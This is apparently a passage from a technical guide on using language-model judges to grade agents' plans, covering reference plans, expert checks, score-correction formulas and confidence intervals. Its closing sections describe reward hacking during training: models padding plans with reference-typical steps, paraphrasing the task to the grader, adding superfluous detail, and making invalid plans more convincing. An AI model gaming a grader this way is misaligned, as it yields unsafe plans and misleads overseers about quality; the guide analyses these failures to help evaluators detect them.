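A language model judge had to find factual errors in a summary. With the summary alone, its balanced accuracy was 0.565, and adding a correct reference summary didn't help (0.552). Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, the share of the errors it flagged that were real, but adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of that gain.

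A likely explanation is that a summary leaves out most of the article, so a judge that treats the reference as the standard may object to a true statement just because it isn't in the reference. A reference plan is also incomplete. R doesn't include a replica, so a judge that relies on R may object to C's replica even if the task allows one.

This is the closest evidence for tasks with many valid solutions, but it concerns summaries. The three researchers also work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions only in a private repository. They do report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their own standard. The individual measurements therefore deserve more weight than the general theory behind them.

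By contrast, Sun and colleagues' judge did better with a reference plan, perhaps because they told it not to require a match (see "Grading when several plans are valid"). The two studies differ in many other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

For a plan, the counterpart of the news article is the task, with its constraints and the facts about the system. A judge should have these whether or not it has a reference. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge four kinds of information in different combinations. The source material raised the share of errors that the judge found by 32 percentage points. A statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. A list of what the plan has to achieve could therefore do more than a second reference plan to stop a judge from rejecting C, though nobody has compared the two directly.

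The judge doesn't need every document the company has. With only the most relevant 11% of the source material, a judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source. Adding ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising the number of false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An outdated description of the database could similarly cause a plan grader to raise more false alarms.

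Missing information does even more harm if an agent revises its work to satisfy the judge. In one experiment, models had to follow detailed instructions and initially met 84% of the constraints. After one round of feedback from a judge that saw their answers but not the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when told to revise without feedback, and 90% when given an exact list of their failures. A judge that saw R but not the migration task might lead an agent to add a maintenance window to C and shut users out unnecessarily.

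### References that the judge writes itself

A team without references can have the judge solve the task first, then grade against its own solution. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks, mostly exam questions, math problems and open-ended conversations.

The judges did much better on questions that they could answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 91% on the questions it had answered correctly and 35% on the rest. (F1 here combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted.)

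This gap exaggerates the difference in judging ability, because F1 also depends on how many of the answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts every answer without reading it, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on either easy or hard questions. If 90% of the answers to the easy questions are right and 20% of the answers to the hard ones are, its F1 is 95% on the easy questions and 33% on the hard ones.

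All 11 judges in the study accepted more answers than they should have, by between 11 and 22 percentage points on average. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer under review was right, they found only a weak correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging an answer to it.

Krumdick's test with pairs of answers avoids this problem, since every pair contains one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o still judged less well on questions it had answered wrongly. This may be partly because wrong answers to harder questions are harder to spot, but a model's own knowledge probably limits its judging.

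With self-generated references, the correlation between how well a model solves tasks and how well it grades them rose by 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues present this as a benefit because a team can then choose a judge by its ability to solve the tasks, which is easier to measure than its ability to grade. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more accurate grading, since it can also result from the judge failing more consistently on the tasks it can't solve.

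Mistakes in the judge's own references are a serious drawback if the agent finds the same tasks difficult. Suppose an agent writes 20 invalid plans, and the judge's references contain the same mistake in 15 of those cases. The comparison can then reveal at most five of the invalid plans. The agent and the judge are likely to share the most mistakes when they are the same model.

Judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study were also more likely, on average, to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and smaller when a human had written the reference. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge's own references can increase this bias even after people have verified them, so it is better to take verified references from a model that is neither the judge nor the agent.

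Automatic graders had this problem before today's judges. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied graders that score translations and summaries without a human reference. According to Krumdick and colleagues, these graders strongly favored the outputs of the model they were built on.

It isn't clear how much this matters for reference plans. GPT-4o ranked high in Nathan and colleagues' study against references it had helped write, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't lead in Sun and colleagues' study against its own, but neither ranking is conclusive (see "Producing the reference plan"). The studies also differed in scoring. Similar habits directly raise a score for closeness to the reference, as in Nathan and colleagues' study, but should matter less when the judge assesses whether the plan would work, as in Sun and colleagues'.

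In a fairer test, two models would each write references for the same tasks, and the judge would grade both models' plans against both sets. Suppose GPT-4o scores 70% and Claude 66% against GPT-4o's references, but GPT-4o scores 62% and Claude 68% against Claude's. GPT-4o leads by four points in the first case and trails by six in the second, so changing who wrote the references moves the gap by ten points. If the gap stayed the same, the test would show no sign that either model benefits from writing the references.

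### Writing the prompt for plans

A prompt that calls the reference "always correct" is suitable only for tasks with one solution and a verified reference. For the migration, a better prompt might read:

> Here are the task, its constraints, the relevant facts about the system, and a plan by an engineer. Other plans may be valid, and the engineer's plan may contain a mistake. For each important difference between the engineer's plan and the agent's plan, explain what would happen if someone carried out the agent's version. For every objection, name the constraint or fact it depends on. Then answer two separate questions: Is the agent's plan valid? Does the engineer's plan break any of the constraints?

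The request to name a constraint or fact is based on a result from Kumar and colleagues. They numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, which reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88. The effect is modest, but citations also save reviewers time. If the judge rejects C because it "has no backup step", the reviewer can see at once that no constraint requires one.

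The second question lets the judge report a fault in the reference instead of grading by it anyway or silently ignoring it. If the judge answers that R can lose new sign-ups, an engineer should check R before anyone uses the grades for that task. The judge may also flag sound references. A team can measure how often this happens by including some references that experts have already checked, along with a few that contain deliberate mistakes.

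Nobody has tested this exact prompt. The closest tested prompt is from Sun and colleagues, and the judge using it still accepted some invalid plans. A cautious team could also run the judge once without the reference and send the plan to a person whenever the two verdicts differ. This would roughly double the computation needed for judging, and it wouldn't catch mistakes the judge makes both times.

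## Checking the grader and correcting its scores

Grades alone don't show how often the grader is wrong. To find out, a team needs experts to judge some of the same plans:

1. *Draw a sample.* Pick plans at random from those the grader has already graded, separately for each agent.
2. *Hide the answers.* Remove the grade, the agent's name and the reference plan. Give the experts the task, its constraints and the facts about the system.
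3. *Judge validity.* Two experts separately decide whether each plan is valid and write down why. A third settles disagreements.
4. *Count the errors.* Calculate the share of valid plans that the grader accepted and the share of invalid plans that it rejected.
5. *Review the disagreements.* Find out why the experts and the grader differ in each case.

The reference stays hidden from the experts so that they don't repeat the grader's mistakes. R itself can be included, unlabeled, among the plans they grade. An expert who passes R has missed the lost sign-ups and may have missed similar faults in other plans.

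A team can also read equal numbers of accepted and rejected plans, but it then has to weight them. Suppose the grader accepted 590 of an agent's 1,000 plans and rejected 410. Experts read 100 plans from each group and find 95 of the accepted plans and 34 of the rejected ones valid. Each accepted plan in the sample stands for 5.9 plans and each rejected one for 4.1, so the team estimates that the grader accepts 80% of valid plans. Without the weights, the estimate would be 95 of 129, or 74%.

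The review shows what to repair. In the online-shop tasks of τ²-bench, Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight false rejections and three false acceptances. In one false acceptance, the agent passed without making the two returns a user had asked for, because the grader counted an unchanged database as correct.

The experts are sometimes wrong, and this can happen even when they agree with the grader, so reviewers should also reread some of the cases where they agree. After any repair, the team needs a new sample to measure the error rates, because the grader now fits the old one.

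### Why the sample needs unusual plans

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of valid plans that take the standard route and 40% of those that take another. Experts who read only standard plans will conclude that it accepts 90% of all valid plans.

Suppose 20% of agent S's valid plans take an unusual route, compared with 60% of agent U's. The grader accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of S's valid plans, but only 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% of U's. A sample of only standard plans isn't enough to estimate either figure.

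A team can end up with such a sample by accident, for example if it asks whoever wrote the references for good plans or makes test plans by editing the references. A random draw avoids this but may contain only a few unusual plans. The team can add more from the rejected plans that share few steps with the reference, as long as it weights them to account for the oversampling.

### The correction formula

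Once a team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of valid plans and *p* the share of all plans that the grader accepts. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the grader accepts a valid plan (the coverage) and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects an invalid one.

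The accepted plans consist of valid plans that the grader recognizes and invalid plans that it misses:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Collecting the terms with θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀), and therefore

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The denominator is *Youden's J*, a measure of the grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to validity, in which case the scores can't be corrected.

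Suppose S and U plan equally well, and the grader rejects 90% of the invalid plans of both.

| | Agent S | Agent U |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans (θ) | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that a valid plan passes (*q*₁) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an invalid plan fails (*q*₀) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Observed score (*p*) | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% |
| Corrected with S's error rates | (0.59 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 70% | (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 50% |
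| Corrected with the agent's own error rates | 70% | (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 70% |

Using S's error rates for both agents widens the gap from 14 points to 20. Applying the same correction to two scores always divides the gap between them by J, so it exaggerates any difference that the grader created and can never change the agents' order. A team that wants to compare agents has to estimate the error rates for each one.

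Vaghasiya and colleagues' results include a similar case. They built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and had experts check its verdicts on 70 tasks. The experts passed 66 runs each by Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3. The automatic grader also passed 66 runs by Sonnet 4.6, but only 62 by MiniMax-M3. With so few false rejections, this difference between the models could be chance.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a clearer example, using biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with shared error rates increased that gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

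### How certain the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain because the grader saw a limited number of plans (*n*), and because the experts saw a limited number of invalid plans (*m*₀) and valid plans (*m*₁). Lee and colleagues combine the three into one variance:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues also make slight adjustments for small samples and publish a short Python program for the calculation. Because the variance is divided by J², a poor grader widens the interval. If J falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and nothing else changes, the interval becomes twice as wide.

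Fiedler uses the *bootstrap* instead. A program draws thousands of new samples from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score for each one. The middle 95% of these scores is the interval. When comparing two agents, the program has to keep both agents' plans for the same task together.

The correction isn't always the best use of the experts' verdicts. Suppose experts judge 200 random plans from each agent and the grader alone judges another 1,000. The table shows the intervals if the rates in the samples match the true rates.

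| Method | Agent S | Agent U |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | 64–76% | 64–76% |
| Correction formula | 61–79% | 56–84% |
| Both combined (PPI++) | 65–75% | 64–76% |

PPI++ starts from the share of valid plans in the experts' sample. It adjusts this share if the grader accepted a larger or smaller proportion of the other plans than of the sample, and it gives the grader less weight the less it agrees with the experts.

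The formula does worst here, and the grader adds little for U even with the better method. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal error rates on valid and invalid plans has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat using the same expert time for a direct estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

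The formula is more useful for later batches of tasks. If the next batch is harder and only 40% of S's plans are valid, the experts' old figure of 70% no longer applies, but the formula still gives the right answer as long as *q*₁ and *q*₀ are unchanged. Lee and colleagues show that the alternatives they examined, including a simple form of the combined method, become biased here. However, harder tasks might lead the agent to write less conventional plans, which would lower *q*₁. A few dozen new expert verdicts would help detect such a drop.

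Confidence intervals also leave out any source of variation the team hasn't sampled. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, where a model judge generates new criteria for each run. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the judge contributed to this variation, which a single run would not have shown.

### What each use of the grade demands

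*Finding faults* is the least demanding use, because a person reads the plan before the agent acts on it. Even a grader that rejects many valid plans can help if its objections are specific and quick to check. But it has to find most serious faults, since people tend to check less carefully when a tool reports no problems. The team should count how many of the faults identified by experts the grader also found, rather than how often its verdicts were right.

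*Ranking agents* requires error rates that are similar for all agents, or separate estimates for each. Lee and colleagues tested whether corrected scores put six chatbots in the same order as human votes did. They repeated the test 100 times with different samples:

| Judge | Share of human-labeled data used to estimate error rates | Right order, raw scores | Right order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
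| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1 and little human data, the correction made the ranking worse, because the errors in the estimated rates were larger than the bias being corrected. If two agents' scores are close, it's often more honest to report a tie.

A grader can be good enough for comparing agents but not for judging a single plan. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts compared two models' research plans for 100 goals. Three experts spent up to 45 minutes each on every goal, 225 hours in total. Agreement between the majority verdict of three model judges and the experts' consensus was low (kappa 0.30), but the judges and the experts favored the same model overall.

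*Deciding whether to proceed* is a decision about an individual plan, so a corrected average doesn't help. The relevant figure is the share of accepted plans that are invalid. For S, this is 30 of every 590 accepted plans, or 5%. For a weak agent with only 20% valid plans and the same grader error rates, it is a third. The share therefore depends on the agent's quality as well as the grader's.

Showing that false acceptances are rare takes many invalid plans. If the grader rejects all of 30 invalid plans, its true rate of false acceptance could still be about 10%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a team would need to see the grader reject all of about 300 invalid plans. Few teams have that many, so a person should still approve the plan for irreversible work like the migration.

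False rejections matter less at this stage because they only take up reviewers' time. For S, reviewers would read 410 rejected plans per 1,000 and find 140 of them valid.

*Rewarding a model in training* is the most demanding use of a grader. The model learns to write whatever scores well, including plans that the grader wrongly accepts, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards.

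### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a judge with a reference makes a better teacher. They worked with general chatbot instructions rather than plans. The training had two stages:

1. *Imitation.* A small model learns to reproduce reference answers that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote for 60,000 instructions.
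2. *Preference optimization.* The small model writes five new answers to each instruction. Acting as its own judge, with the reference in the prompt, it compares all ten pairs of answers. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely.

The table shows how well the trained models did against GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, according to other model judges.

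| Reward in the second stage | Llama-3-8B (AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard) | Qwen2.5-7B (AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Words shared with the reference (ROUGE) | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| Similarity of meaning to the reference (BERTScore) | 58.8 / 53.0 | 55.3 / 64.5 |
| Judge without the reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| Judge with the reference | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
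| ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

The reference improved the judge's results by 2 to 6 points, and the judge did much better than the two similarity measures on AlpacaEval. The reference still helped when Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, though by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval.

These results support showing a reference to the judge, but they don't show that the same method would produce valid plans. No people judged the trained models' answers, and a chatbot answer can be somewhat better or worse without being unsafe. The judge's prompt also discourages content beyond the reference, which may keep chatbot answers short but would count against C's replica.

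### How a model can earn the reward without planning well

If a model in training writes plans B and C for the migration and the reward is step F1 against R, B scores 0.91 and C scores 0.36. Training then makes B, the unsafe plan, more likely and C, the safe one, less likely.

The model can also learn which steps the references usually contain and add them to every plan. If it adds a backup and a maintenance window to C, the plan has eight steps, five of which match R. Step F1 doubles to 0.71, although the added outage makes the plan worse.

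Training a model to imitate references can fail in a similar way. When Goel and colleagues trained a small model on reference research plans, the share of requirements its plans met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model copied the references' style, even their first word, but its plans missed requirements stated in the task. Imitation worked for Shi and colleagues, perhaps because their references were better. Goel and colleagues describe their own references as vague summaries, and the references met only 24.1% of the requirements.

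A list of requirements is harder to satisfy by copying, but the model can still repeat the task back to the grader. For the migration, a plan could promise that "no customer records will be lost". Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, warn that a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the task if the task and the grading criteria come from the same material. They write tasks from the goal and background of a research paper and criteria from its method and experiments. By their measure, 3.7% of the criteria leak into the task, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets.

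Goel and colleagues count a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan is specific, justified and free of obvious flaws. Without these checks, the trained model met 19.8% of the criteria instead of 29.7%. They also limit plans to 750 words, since a longer plan has more chances to mention something in the criteria.

The reward eventually became misleading anyway. The grader, a frozen copy of the model before training, had the criteria and a reference solution. Its scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues used the version of the model from step 100. The experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but found the original model's plans more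 feasible and slightly clearer.

Correcting scores with old error rates can hide this problem. Suppose 70% of S's plans are still valid after training, but S has learned to make its invalid ones more convincing, so *q*₀ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The observed score rises from 59% to 68%, and correcting it with the old rates gives 83%. A team that trains on such a reward should have experts judge a new sample at regular intervals and stop training when the reward rises but the share of valid plans doesn't.
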